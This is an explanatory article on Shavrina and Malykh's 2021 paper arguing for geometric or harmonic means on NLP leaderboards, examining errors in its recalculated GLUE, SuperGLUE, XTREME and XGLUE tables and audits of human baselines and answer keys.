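# "How not to Lie with a Benchmark": Tatiana Shavrina and Valentin Malykh on ranking language models

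## The paper and its argument for a different average

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A task might be answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their overall score on a benchmark. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argued that the best-known leaderboards compute this score with the wrong kind of average. They re-ranked four leaderboards with two other averages and reported that humans still came first on GLUE and SuperGLUE, the standard English tests of the time.

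Tatiana Shavrina and Valentin Malykh presented "How not to Lie with a Benchmark" in 2021 at "I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. At the time, Shavrina worked at SberDevices, part of the Russian bank Sberbank, and at the AI Research Institute in Moscow. Malykh worked at Huawei's Noah's Ark lab and Kazan Federal University. With other colleagues, they had already built *RussianSuperGLUE* (2020), the first general language-understanding benchmark for Russian.

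*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (Ruder, 2021) describes a benchmark as a combination of datasets, metrics and a way to aggregate performance. The metric turns a system's answers on one task into a score. It is often accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but some tasks use other measures on other scales. The aggregation rule then combines the task scores into one number. GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) use the arithmetic mean, with equal weight for every task. SuperGLUE's designers said they chose this simple approach because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks. The systems' scores are shown alongside a human baseline, the score that human annotators obtained on the same tasks, and many people in the field treat passing it as a milestone.

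In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE. A single model scored 89.9, against 89.8 for humans, and an ensemble, which combines several trained models, scored 90.3. VentureBeat reported the result under the headline *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, and the AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual survey of the field, listed it among the signs that language systems were improving faster than the tests used to measure them. Microsoft's announcement was more cautious, conceding that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

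The task scores in *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper that describes the model, show that its victory was narrow. The ensemble beat the human baseline on three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and lost on five. Most of its advantage came from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, where it led by 9.1 points. Without MultiRC, the human average would have been 93.1 and DeBERTa's 92.3. So one can doubt the headline without any argument about averages, and Shavrina and Malykh had good reason to examine how the overall score was calculated.

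### The complaint and the remedy

Shavrina and Malykh object that the arithmetic mean treats different tasks as if they were alike. It ignores how widely a system's scores vary across tasks and how large the test sets are. In SuperGLUE, these range from 146 items for the Winograd schema task (working out what a pronoun refers to) to 10,000 for ReCoRD (filling gaps in news text). Some tasks are also more likely than others to have leaked, meaning that test material or something close to it appears in the training data. The data also differ in age, since researchers collected the material for one SuperGLUE task in 2005 and for others in 2019.

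Shavrina and Malykh proposed to keep equal weights and change the formula. For task scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the three candidates are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n}{n}$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = \sqrt[n]{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n}$$

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are equal when all the scores are equal. Otherwise, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is lower still.

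Suppose system A scores 90 and 50 on two tasks, and system B scores 70 and 69. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 70 to 69.5, but B has the higher geometric mean, 69.5 to 67.1, and the higher harmonic mean, 69.5 to 64.3. The geometric and harmonic means favor B because they give extra weight to a system's lower scores. If A gains one point on its weak task, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.5, its geometric mean by 0.67 and its harmonic mean by 0.82. If it gains that point on its strong task instead, the three means rise by 0.5, 0.37 and 0.25.

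Whether B is the better system depends on what someone wants it for. A user who needs both tasks done tolerably would pick B, but one who can send each task to a different system would keep A for the first. The paper argues for balance on mathematical grounds instead, claiming that the arithmetic mean is inappropriate for this kind of number. This claim relies on an older dispute about the speed of computers.

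### What the speed tests taught

The title echoes Fleming and Wallace's *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), which dealt with normalised results, meaning the time a machine takes to run a program divided by the time a reference machine takes. They held that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean.

A small case shows the trouble. Machine P runs two programs in 10 and 20 seconds, and machine Q runs them in 20 and 10. With P as the reference, Q's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% slower than P. With Q as the reference, P looks 25% slower than Q. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1 in either direction. This holds generally, because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

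$$\sqrt[n]{\frac{x_1}{r_1} \cdots \frac{x_n}{r_n}} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{x_1 \cdots x_n}}{\sqrt[n]{r_1 \cdots r_n}}$$

The reference scores $r_i$ appear only in the denominator, which is the same for every system, so they cannot affect the ranking.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, rejected the advice two years later. Smith's premise was that one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same set of programs in less time, so a good average has to follow total time. In the article's example, three computers run two programs, each with 100 million arithmetic operations.

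| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time on program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes long before the others, yet the arithmetic mean of the speeds puts it last. The geometric mean is the same for computers 1 and 2, although computer 1 takes nine times as long as computer 2. Only the harmonic mean ranks the computers by total time. The reason is that if each of $n$ programs does the same amount of work $F$ in time $T_i$, its speed is $F/T_i$, and the harmonic mean of the speeds is $nF / \sum T_i$, which is total work divided by total time.

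Smith therefore recommended the arithmetic mean for times and the harmonic mean for rates, but did not recommend the geometric mean for either. The geometric mean is independent of the reference machine, but he wrote that it was consistent only in being "consistently wrong". In an example he took from Fleming and Wallace's article, three processors have weighted average times of 28, 38 and 32, and the geometric mean ranks the slowest, at 38, as the fastest.

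Shavrina and Malykh cite Smith's article as support for using the geometric mean on results normalised to one of the competitors, but Smith rejects that practice. They also do not mention that he approves of the arithmetic mean for times, which shows that he did not object to the arithmetic mean itself.

Computer architects have not settled the question since. In 2024 Lieven Eeckhout's "R.I.P. geomean speedup" recommended replacing the geometric mean with a harmonic mean of speed-ups. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, objects that this assumes someone runs the programs back to back and cares about the total time. On one server a program in the widely used SPEC suite takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the longer one 4.5 times as important. If a 10% gain on either should count the same, the geometric mean is the right choice. Nematallah also found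 that most papers at MICRO 2023, an architecture conference, did not state which aggregation rule they used.

Teaching material raises similar doubts about the geometric mean. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, praises it for not depending on the reference machine but criticises it for failing to predict running time. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) still follows Fleming and Wallace in condemning arithmetic averages of normalised results, but warns that the geometric mean has no simple interpretation and can also mislead.

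The choice of average now affects rankings of AI systems too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) measures how much AI agents can speed up existing programs. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speed-up, 2.13 times, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the main score. That score gives the same ranking as a harmonic mean that counts failed attempts as no change.

Smith and Nematallah apply the same principle but reach different answers. Both decide which quantity matters, then choose the mean that tracks it. In Nematallah's version, the geometric mean is right when relative changes in that quantity matter. When absolute changes matter, the arithmetic mean is right if the measured number is directly proportional to the quantity, and the harmonic mean is right if it is inversely proportional.

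The geometric mean clearly suits forecasting benchmarks such as *fev-bench*, where scores are ratios to a common reference and errors have no natural maximum. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 forecasting tasks for it, from energy demand to retail sales. For each task, they divide a model's error by the error of Seasonal Naive, a simple method that repeats the previous season's values. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take the geometric mean and subtract it from 1. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another gets no credit overall, which seems right. The ranking would also be the same with another baseline, as long as no ratio hits the limits.

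### Accuracies are a different kind of number

A score of 90 on a SuperGLUE task usually means that the system answered 90% of the questions correctly. The number of correct answers is divided by the number of questions, which is the same for every system, and not by a rival's performance. The contradiction between machines P and Q therefore cannot arise from this division.

It is a rate only in a loose sense. Smith's harmonic mean works because every program does the same work and the time varies. In a test the number of questions is fixed and the number of correct answers varies, so the calculation runs the other way. If task $i$ has $n_i$ questions and the system's accuracy on it is $a_i$, its accuracy over all questions together is

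$$\frac{\sum n_i a_i}{\sum n_i}$$

This is an arithmetic mean weighted by the number of questions. Nematallah likewise arrives at an arithmetic mean weighted by the number of requests for cache hit ratios, the share of memory requests that a processor can serve from its fast local store. Applied to accuracies, the reasoning in the literature on speed tests therefore supports an arithmetic mean if the aim is to count correct answers.

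Benchmark designers may well not want to score models by their total number of correct answers. In a pool of SuperGLUE's smallest and largest test sets, the 146 Winograd items would make up 1.4% of the total, and the size of a test set is a poor guide to the importance of the skill it tests. Weighting tasks equally is a judgement about their importance. Using a geometric mean with equal weights keeps that judgement and adds another, that a weak result should count for more than a strong one.

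Shavrina and Malykh also appeal to F1, a common measure for systems that pick items out of a collection. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the system selected. The harmonic mean prevents a system from scoring well by selecting everything. Such a system has a recall of 100%, but if its precision is 1%, the harmonic mean is about 2%, while the arithmetic mean is 50.5%. Precision and recall also have the same numerator, the number of correct selections, so their harmonic mean is again a total divided by a total, as in Smith's example. Neither reason applies to two tasks in a benchmark, so the success of F1 does not settle how to average their scores. A system cannot raise its score on pronouns by giving up on reading comprehension in the way that it can trade precision for recall, and the two scores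 have no common numerator.

Changing the average also doesn't fix the defects that the paper lists. None of the three formulas contains a term for the size of a test set. One Winograd question is worth about 0.7 of a point on its own task, compared with 0.01 for one ReCoRD item. That Winograd question moves DeBERTa's overall score by 0.09 of a point in the eight-task arithmetic mean, so DeBERTa's lead over humans amounts to about six such questions. In the geometric mean, the question moves the score by 0.08, so the small test set adds almost as much noise as before.

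Leaks can distort the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If system A from the earlier example had seen some of the answers to its weak task and rose from 50 to 60, its arithmetic mean would gain 5 points and its geometric mean 6.4. A benchmark designer who wants to correct for leaks, age or small samples has to set weights, clean the data or report margins of error.

Zero and negative scores cause another difficulty, which Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, because it requires dividing by zero. Negative scores do occur. SuperGLUE's diagnostic set, an extra test that does not count towards the official score, uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Shifting that scale upwards could make every value positive, but it can change the order of systems under a geometric mean, whereas under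 an arithmetic mean it adds the same constant to every system's average.

The geometric mean has a better defence than the ones in the paper. If a leaderboard is meant to compare machines with people, each task score can be divided by the human baseline for that task. Fleming and Wallace's argument then applies, and the geometric mean gives the same ranking before and after the division.

But the defence has a problem with accuracies that it does not have with running times. Accuracy has a ceiling, so anyone can report the same result as an error rate instead. Suppose one system has accuracies of 99 and 80 on two tasks, and another has 90 on both. The second wins by the geometric mean of accuracies, 90 to 89.0. Their error rates are 1 and 20 for the first system and 10 and 10 for the second, so the first wins by the geometric mean of errors, 4.5 to 10, where lower is better. The ranking reverses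 even though both systems gave the same answers. The harmonic mean can reverse it in the same way. The arithmetic mean cannot, because the average error is always 100 minus the average accuracy. Voting rules also avoid the problem, because they use only the order of the systems on each task.

Anyone who defends the geometric mean therefore has to explain why ratios of accuracies matter and ratios of errors do not. This is hard when accuracy is near 100%, because going from 99% to 99.5% halves the errors but raises accuracy by only half a percent.

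The choice of mean also matters less on a real leaderboard than these examples suggest. Smith's computer 1 ran one program a thousand times as fast as the other, while DeBERTa's eight task scores on SuperGLUE all lie between 75 and 99. For scores this close, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. Scores with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 10 points lose about 0.6 of a point, and two systems with similar scatter lose about the same. If the runner-up's standard deviation is 10, the leader's would have to be about 14 to overturn a half-point lead like the one DeBERTa had over humans.

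## Recalculating the leaderboards

Shavrina and Malykh took each system's public task scores as of May 2021 and recalculated its overall score with the geometric and harmonic means. They did not use the median or the mode, because with only about ten scores per system these can leave competitors tied. They covered GLUE, SuperGLUE and two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME (40 languages) and XGLUE (19 languages). They reported large changes in rank, although a change of mean should seldom reorder a leaderboard with scores this close together.

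On GLUE, humans rose from 16th place to first, DeBERTa and the model ranked just below it each dropped one place, and T5 climbed from sixth to fourth. On SuperGLUE, humans rose from third to first, and Nezha-Plus and PAI ALBERT, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions. The order on XTREME and XGLUE did not change. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

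The GLUE table gives DeBERTa an arithmetic mean of 90.80 and a geometric mean of 86.25, a pair that looks wrong. A gap of 4.5 points requires a standard deviation of about 29 points, but the eight DeBERTa scores in the same row have a standard deviation of about 8.

### Different columns for different means

Jianlin Su explained the gap in *Start with Nonsense, Fabricate the Data?* on 4 December 2021, a day after the paper came out. Su had almost finished a blog post recommending the paper, but checked its tables and turned the post into an attack.

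GLUE has nine tasks but eleven columns of results, because one task has two columns and the diagnostic set adds another. The paper prints eight of the eleven. Su worked out that the arithmetic means leave out the diagnostic set for everyone, while the geometric and harmonic means include it for the models but not for humans. Including it lowers the models' means without affecting the humans', because models do far worse on the diagnostic set than on the other tasks. DeBERTa's score on it must be about 53, judging by the printed averages.

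On SuperGLUE, the arithmetic means cover the eight official tasks. The geometric and harmonic means also include two diagnostic sets, for both humans and models. The paper prints all ten columns, so readers can recalculate the means. The table below compares humans with DeBERTa on the same columns.

| Columns averaged | | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, eight official tasks | DeBERTa | 90.29 | 89.90 | 89.48 |
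| | Humans | 89.79 | 89.09 | 88.32 |
| SuperGLUE, with both diagnostic sets | DeBERTa | 88.26 | 87.60 | 86.89 |
| | Humans | 89.44 | 88.73 | 87.96 |
| GLUE, the eight printed columns | DeBERTa | 90.12 | 89.70 | 89.25 |
| | Humans | 85.79 | 85.05 | 84.25 |
| GLUE, all eleven columns | DeBERTa | about 87.4 | 86.25 | 84.78 |
| | Humans | about 86.9 | 86.25 | 85.56 |

On SuperGLUE's official tasks, DeBERTa beats humans on every mean. Its lead grows from 0.5 points to 1.2 as the mean penalizes low scores more heavily, although this change was supposed to restore humans to first place. The lead grows because humans score only 66.85 on MultiRC.

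With the diagnostic sets added, humans lead on every mean, including the arithmetic one. The arithmetic mean also puts all six systems in the paper's table in their new order, with humans and DeBERTa followed by T5+Meena (87.73), T5 (87.19), PAI ALBERT (86.31) and Nezha-Plus (83.20). The two extra columns therefore account for the whole reordering. Nezha-Plus falls from 86.7 to 82.3 in the paper. About 3.5 points of that drop come from its weak diagnostic scores and only 0.9 from the change of mean.

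Shavrina and Malykh's own table of summary statistics gives total scores of 894.40 for humans, 882.55 for DeBERTa and 877.25 for T5+Meena. These are sums over ten columns, so the arithmetic means over the same columns are 89.4, 88.3 and 87.7. The table instead lists the official averages over eight tasks, which are 89.8, 90.3 and 90.2. Shavrina and Malykh remarked that humans had the highest total, but not that averaging over the ten columns gives the same order as the totals.

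Across the eight printed GLUE columns, humans rank last, 3.9 points behind the weakest of the five models. They beat DeBERTa on three columns, by at most 1.2 points, but trail it by 13.6 points on a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

When humans and models are compared on all eleven GLUE columns, the choice of mean affects the ranking, although Su held that the three means would give practically the same ranking if everyone faced the same tasks. Shavrina and Malykh leave the human score for GLUE's diagnostic set out of their averages, though they describe where it came from (six researchers labelled 50 sentence pairs). *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives that score as 0.80, or 80 on the scale of the other columns. With it included, DeBERTa leads on the arithmetic mean, DeBERTa and humans tie on the geometric mean, and humans lead every model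 in Shavrina and Malykh's table on the harmonic mean. This happens because, as Shavrina and Malykh explained, one very weak result sharply lowers the harmonic mean. The finding is much smaller than a rise from 16th place, though, and it depends on a test outside the official score and on 50 labelled pairs.

### Means in an impossible order

The other two leaderboards have errors that a reader can spot without recalculating the averages. For any set of scores, the arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean, and the geometric mean is never lower than the harmonic mean. If a row breaks this order, at least one of its three averages is wrong or was calculated from different scores.

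For any set of positive scores, the arithmetic mean is at least as high as the geometric mean, which is at least as high as the harmonic mean. All five model rows for XTREME break this rule. The best model, VECO, has an arithmetic mean of 81.10, a geometric mean of 81.70 and a harmonic mean of 81.27. The arithmetic mean is the official score, which averages nine tasks, while the other two means average four category scores. The arithmetic mean of those four scores is 82.13.

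Two XGLUE rows for text-generation tasks contain miscalculated geometric means. The Unicoder baseline scores 10.6 and 10.7 on the two tasks, so its geometric mean should be 10.65, but it appears as 9.10, which is lower than either score. MP-Tune scores 8.1 and 9.4, so its geometric mean should be 8.73, not 7.10. Correcting these figures does not change the order of the two systems.

XTREME also lacks a human score for sentence retrieval, the task of finding a sentence's translation in another language, so the table has 0.00001 in that cell. The human averages must have been calculated without it, because including it would make the geometric mean about 1.7 instead of 93.21. The models' averages, however, include retrieval. On the three categories with scores for both, humans remain far ahead, with an arithmetic mean of 93.3 against 79.0 for the best model, T-ULRv2, which the paper ranks three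 places behind humans. VECO is ahead of T-ULRv2 in the paper's ranking because of its retrieval score.

### Whether the diagnostic sets should count

The disagreement on SuperGLUE is about whether the two diagnostic sets belong in the average. Wang and colleagues left them out because they meant the sets for analysis. The broad-coverage set consists of sentence pairs written by experts and tagged with the linguistic phenomenon each pair tests, such as double negation. It has no training data of its own, so teams use the model they trained for RTE, one of the official tasks. A ten-column average therefore partly counts the same skill twice. The other set, Winogender, tests whether a model changes its answer when a pronoun changes from male to female.

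There is a good case for counting the broad-coverage set anyway. Humans scored 76.6 on it and DeBERTa 66.7, a wider human lead than on any official task. That gap is relevant to whether machines understand English as well as people do. Adding either diagnostic set alone puts humans ahead of DeBERTa on the arithmetic mean.

The leaderboard's metrics use different scales, which is a reason for caution. Random guessing earns a Matthews correlation of about 0 on the broad-coverage set, but an accuracy of about 50% when there are two possible answers. Wang and colleagues estimated human performance on the broad-coverage set at 88% accuracy and a correlation of 0.77, so the same answers score 11 points lower when measured by correlation. The geometric and harmonic means give extra weight to low scores, including those that are low because of the metric.

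Winogender is also a problem, because half of its score in the paper's table is gender parity, the share of sentence pairs on which a model gives the same answer for both genders. A model that gives one answer to everything gets 100 for parity. In tests by Wang and colleagues, such a baseline had a parity of 100 and an accuracy of 50, which average to 75, more than humans score on MultiRC.

A later system shows what can happen when a diagnostic score enters the average. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* that their model, Vega v2, took first place on SuperGLUE in October 2022 with 91.3, against 89.8 for humans. Their results leave out both diagnostic sets. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, list Vega v2's scores as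 −0.4 on the broad-coverage set and 100.0 on Winogender. In 2019 Wang and colleagues had got −0.4 and a gender parity of 100 from a crude baseline that averages word vectors. Perhaps the Vega team made no effort on tests that could not affect its rank.

With those two scores included, Vega's arithmetic mean drops to 83 at most, and its harmonic mean becomes about −4. Its geometric mean is undefined, because the product of the ten scores is negative and has no real tenth root. If the model had scored +0.4 instead, which is just as close to guessing, its geometric mean would have been about 53. A leaderboard that used the geometric mean would need a special rule for such cases.

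Humans also lost their 2021 lead on ten columns within about a year and a half, even though the ten include the columns that had favored them. ST-MoE-32B, the runner-up to Vega in October 2022, did well on both diagnostic sets. Combining its official scores with the diagnostic scores that Declerck and colleagues list gives an arithmetic mean of 89.8, against 89.4 for humans. It also leads on the geometric mean, 89.2 to 88.7, and on the harmonic mean, 88.7 to 87.9. These figures use gender parity alone for Winogender.

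Rankings often depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by the arithmetic mean of their SuperGLUE scores on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different winners. The order of the top three came out differently in almost 60 of the 70 cases. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, four ways of leaving out one task gave three different winners.

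In the same exercise with humans and DeBERTa, DeBERTa leads on all 35 four-task selections that include MultiRC, while humans lead on 28 of the 35 that don't. Including or excluding MultiRC affects this comparison more than the choice of mean does.

Shavrina and Malykh cite *The Benchmark Lottery* in their introduction for the point that different selections of tasks produce different leaderboards. Their own SuperGLUE result is an example. In that paper, Dehghani and colleagues also mention the geometric mean as an option, but for a narrower problem. Because scores have a ceiling, tasks on which models still have room to improve can dominate differences in a simple average.

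### Reception

The numbers do not support Su's claim that the data was "completely fabricated". In all six rows of the SuperGLUE table, the geometric mean is correct for the ten printed scores. The arithmetic means look like official scores copied from the leaderboard, since DeBERTa's appears as 90.30, the published 90.3 with a zero added, while recalculating it gives 90.29. Shavrina and Malykh also say that GLUE has eleven tasks and SuperGLUE ten, and that the official score is the average of all the tasks. They seem to have believed that the official averages and their geometric means were calculated from the same scores. The miscount is easy to make, and Declerck and colleagues also describe SuperGLUE as a collection of ten tasks.

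None of this makes the result correct. Su's explanation of the columns is right, and the error produced the paper's main finding. The missing human diagnostic score on GLUE is harder to excuse than the miscount, because the paper mentions that score. Still, the tables show careless work and no evidence of intent to mislead.

Searches in English and Chinese found no reply from Shavrina or Malykh and no correction. In April 2026 the workshop record for their paper still had the original abstract, including the statement that models had not reached human level on SuperGLUE.

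The claim also appears in later research. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), which Shavrina co-authored, proposes ranking systems by voting rules. It cites the 2021 paper as showing that the arithmetic mean ranks the top systems inconsistently with the other means. But its own results point the other way, since the arithmetic and geometric means gave the same top seven among 30 systems on GLUE and among 22 on SuperGLUE. The human baseline came fourth on SuperGLUE under both means.

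Rofin and colleagues did find differences lower down the rankings. They compared the full rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE figure conflicts with their other results, however. 22 systems make 231 pairs, and a correlation of 0.45 implies that the two means order roughly 64 of those pairs differently. But Rofin and colleagues also report that both means pick the same top one, three, five and seven systems and the same bottom five. That allows fewer than 60 disagreements, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

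## Audits of human baselines and benchmarks

The recalculated leaderboards treat humans as one more competitor with a fixed score on each task. In a list of open questions near the end of their paper, Shavrina and Malykh noted that the human scores on different tasks came from very different procedures, but they left the matter outside the paper's scope.

XTREME is Shavrina and Malykh's clearest example. Its human scores come from the original datasets, which cover only some of its languages, and its designers extended those scores to the rest. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), the designers had no human score and assumed 97%, a figure based on a 2011 article by Christopher Manning. They also had no human score for recognizing names, the other task in the same category, so the category's human score of 97.0 is the assumed figure. On the two other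 categories with human scores, humans still lead the model T-ULRv2 by about 91 to 81. In their conclusion, Shavrina and Malykh mistakenly attribute the extended scores to XGLUE, which has no human scores.

They also write that GLUE's human scores come from the original datasets and are based on at most 200 examples. But the scores in their table match those in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which used up to 500 examples per task.

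### Collecting the human scores

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, who each practised on 20 examples of a task and had to get at least 65% right before answering the real items. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The overall score was 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. DeBERTa scored 71.5, well above the crowdworkers but about level with the students.

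Practice matters as well as expertise. Humans trail DeBERTa most on GLUE's paired-questions task. The crowdworkers had seen 20 examples of it, while BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman could not find short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so the workers had to guess at a definition that BERT could learn from the data. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy fell from 89.3 to 77.8, below the workers' 80.4.

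In their 2023 audit, Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE's human scores were even less uniform. People answered 300 of the 1,400 items in WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and 500 of the 3,000 in RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE's designers, Wang and colleagues, collected the human scores for six other sets themselves. Declerck and colleagues report that people answered 100 items in each, which is correct except for the Winograd set, where workers answered all 146.

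Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the sets that Wang and colleagues handled, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay held human scores down. This may be true, but they had no data comparing people paid different rates for the same task, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Most of the human scores come from majority votes, but the WiC score is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. People often get the same ambiguous items wrong, so the actual gain would be smaller, but the human average still mixes majority votes with individual scores.

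Small samples add random error. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89% on 100 items. The standard error, a measure of how far such a result typically strays by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points, so the human score is statistically indistinguishable from DeBERTa's 90.4. Three other sets have the same problem.

| Test set | Items people answered | Items in the full set | Human score | Standard error | DeBERTa |
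|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 3.1 | 90.4 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 77.5 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 1.1 | 93.2 |
| Broad-coverage diagnostic set | 100 | 1,104 | 76.6 | about 6.5 | 66.7 |

The last standard error assumes that the two possible answers are about equally common. The Matthews correlation is then roughly twice the accuracy minus 1, so its standard error is twice that of the accuracy. None of the four gaps between humans and DeBERTa reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for calling a difference real. The perfect human score on COPA, a task of choosing the likelier cause or effect, comes from 100 items, so the true error rate could be as high as 3%. DeBERTa scored 98.4 on that task.

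These errors carry over into the overall scores. The human average over SuperGLUE's eight official tasks has a standard error of about 0.5 points from BoolQ, WiC and RTE alone, which is as large as DeBERTa's lead. With the diagnostic sets included, the standard error is at least 0.8 points and the human lead is 1.2. So the data support neither Microsoft's claim that DeBERTa had passed humans nor Shavrina and Malykh's claim that humans remained ahead. Using a different type of mean doesn't help, because every type is calculated from the same uncertain scores.

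### Wrong answers in the key

The answer keys contain errors that larger samples would not fix. In one MultiRC question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. In another, about an art collector who died at 81, it accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81".

Such errors matter especially on MultiRC because half of its score is exact match, which gives credit for a question only if every candidate answer has the right label. A careful reader can lose the whole question because of one wrong label in the answer key. Humans scored 51.9 on exact match and 81.8 on the other half. The answer key's accuracy also matters for the overall ranking, because MultiRC is the task that puts DeBERTa ahead of humans. Declerck and colleagues list people as having answered the whole MultiRC test set, but Wang and colleagues note that the human scores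 come from an earlier release that contained only part of it.

WiC has disputed answers too. In 2022 Declerck and colleagues put six of its items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the answer key on three. One of the three items pairs "fall asleep" with "she fell to pieces", which the key marks as the same sense of "fall". All three were already on the auditors' list of doubtful items, so the experiment does not show how common such cases are.

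A model can do well on a flawed answer key by learning its patterns. In CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task about whether a speaker is committed to a claim, Declerck and colleagues found that the answer is usually "true" if the claim appears word for word in the text and "false" if it follows a phrase like "I don't think". A person who reads "I don't think they should abolish it" may reasonably decide that the speaker is unsure.

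Most of these faults lower the human score, so well-trained and well-paid people would probably beat the published baseline, though nobody knows by how much. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language models, but said they could not claim that humans were still better either.

The choice of tasks favored humans from the start. Wang and colleagues ran BERT and a human baseline on candidate tasks for SuperGLUE and dropped those where BERT won or came close. On one rejected task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. This selection made sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it partly explains the human lead of nearly 20 points in 2019. A human first place on SuperGLUE would therefore be weak evidence that people understand English better than models in general. Models later caught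 up on tasks chosen because BERT did badly on them.

### Whether the tasks measure understanding

Even a perfect human baseline would not establish a benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A system might score well on a reading task without reading the passage if the wording of the questions gives the answers away.

Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, looked for such giveaways in the benchmark that Shavrina and Malykh had helped to build. They wrote simple rules by hand, based on features such as the number of words in a text or the first words of a question. Where no rule applied, they gave the most common answer in the training and validation data. In the validation data for DaNetQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the answer was "no"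 for every question that began with the Russian for "does it belong to".

| Task | Rules | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWSD (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.840 |
| RCB (whether a text supports a claim), accuracy | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.702 |
| TERRa (whether one text follows from another) | 0.549 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| DaNetQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.642 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| PARus (likelier cause or effect) | 0.478 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
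| Overall score | 0.468 | 0.679 | 0.811 |

The most striking result is on the pronoun task, where the answer is "false" for 67% of the test items, so a program that always answers "false" scores 0.669. Several models, including a multilingual version of T5, had exactly that score. The models that seem to have attempted the task did worse, at 0.545 to 0.649. The top scores on this task are therefore not evidence of an ability to resolve pronouns.

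Iazykova and colleagues conclude that shallow cues probably explain a significant part of the best models' performance. Their results only partly support this. The rules score close to the best model on RWSD and RCB, where the models were weak, but far below it on the tasks where models did well, and no better than chance on PARus. Iazykova and colleagues also had no direct evidence that the models used these cues.

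The evidence for English is better. Declerck and colleagues cite experiments in which BERT reached near-human accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped to chance or below on items where the usual word cues suggested the wrong answer. Such cues can evidently produce high scores, but it is still unclear how much they contributed to any particular leaderboard result.

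Iazykova and colleagues used version 1.1 of Russian SuperGLUE, the latest at the time, so the revision from version 1.0 had not removed these cues. They sent the maintainers a collection of annotation errors and asked for more varied data, test sets in which the balance of answers reveals less, and an official score for always giving the most common answer. Publishing that score would take little work, and it would have immediately exposed the problem with the pronoun results.

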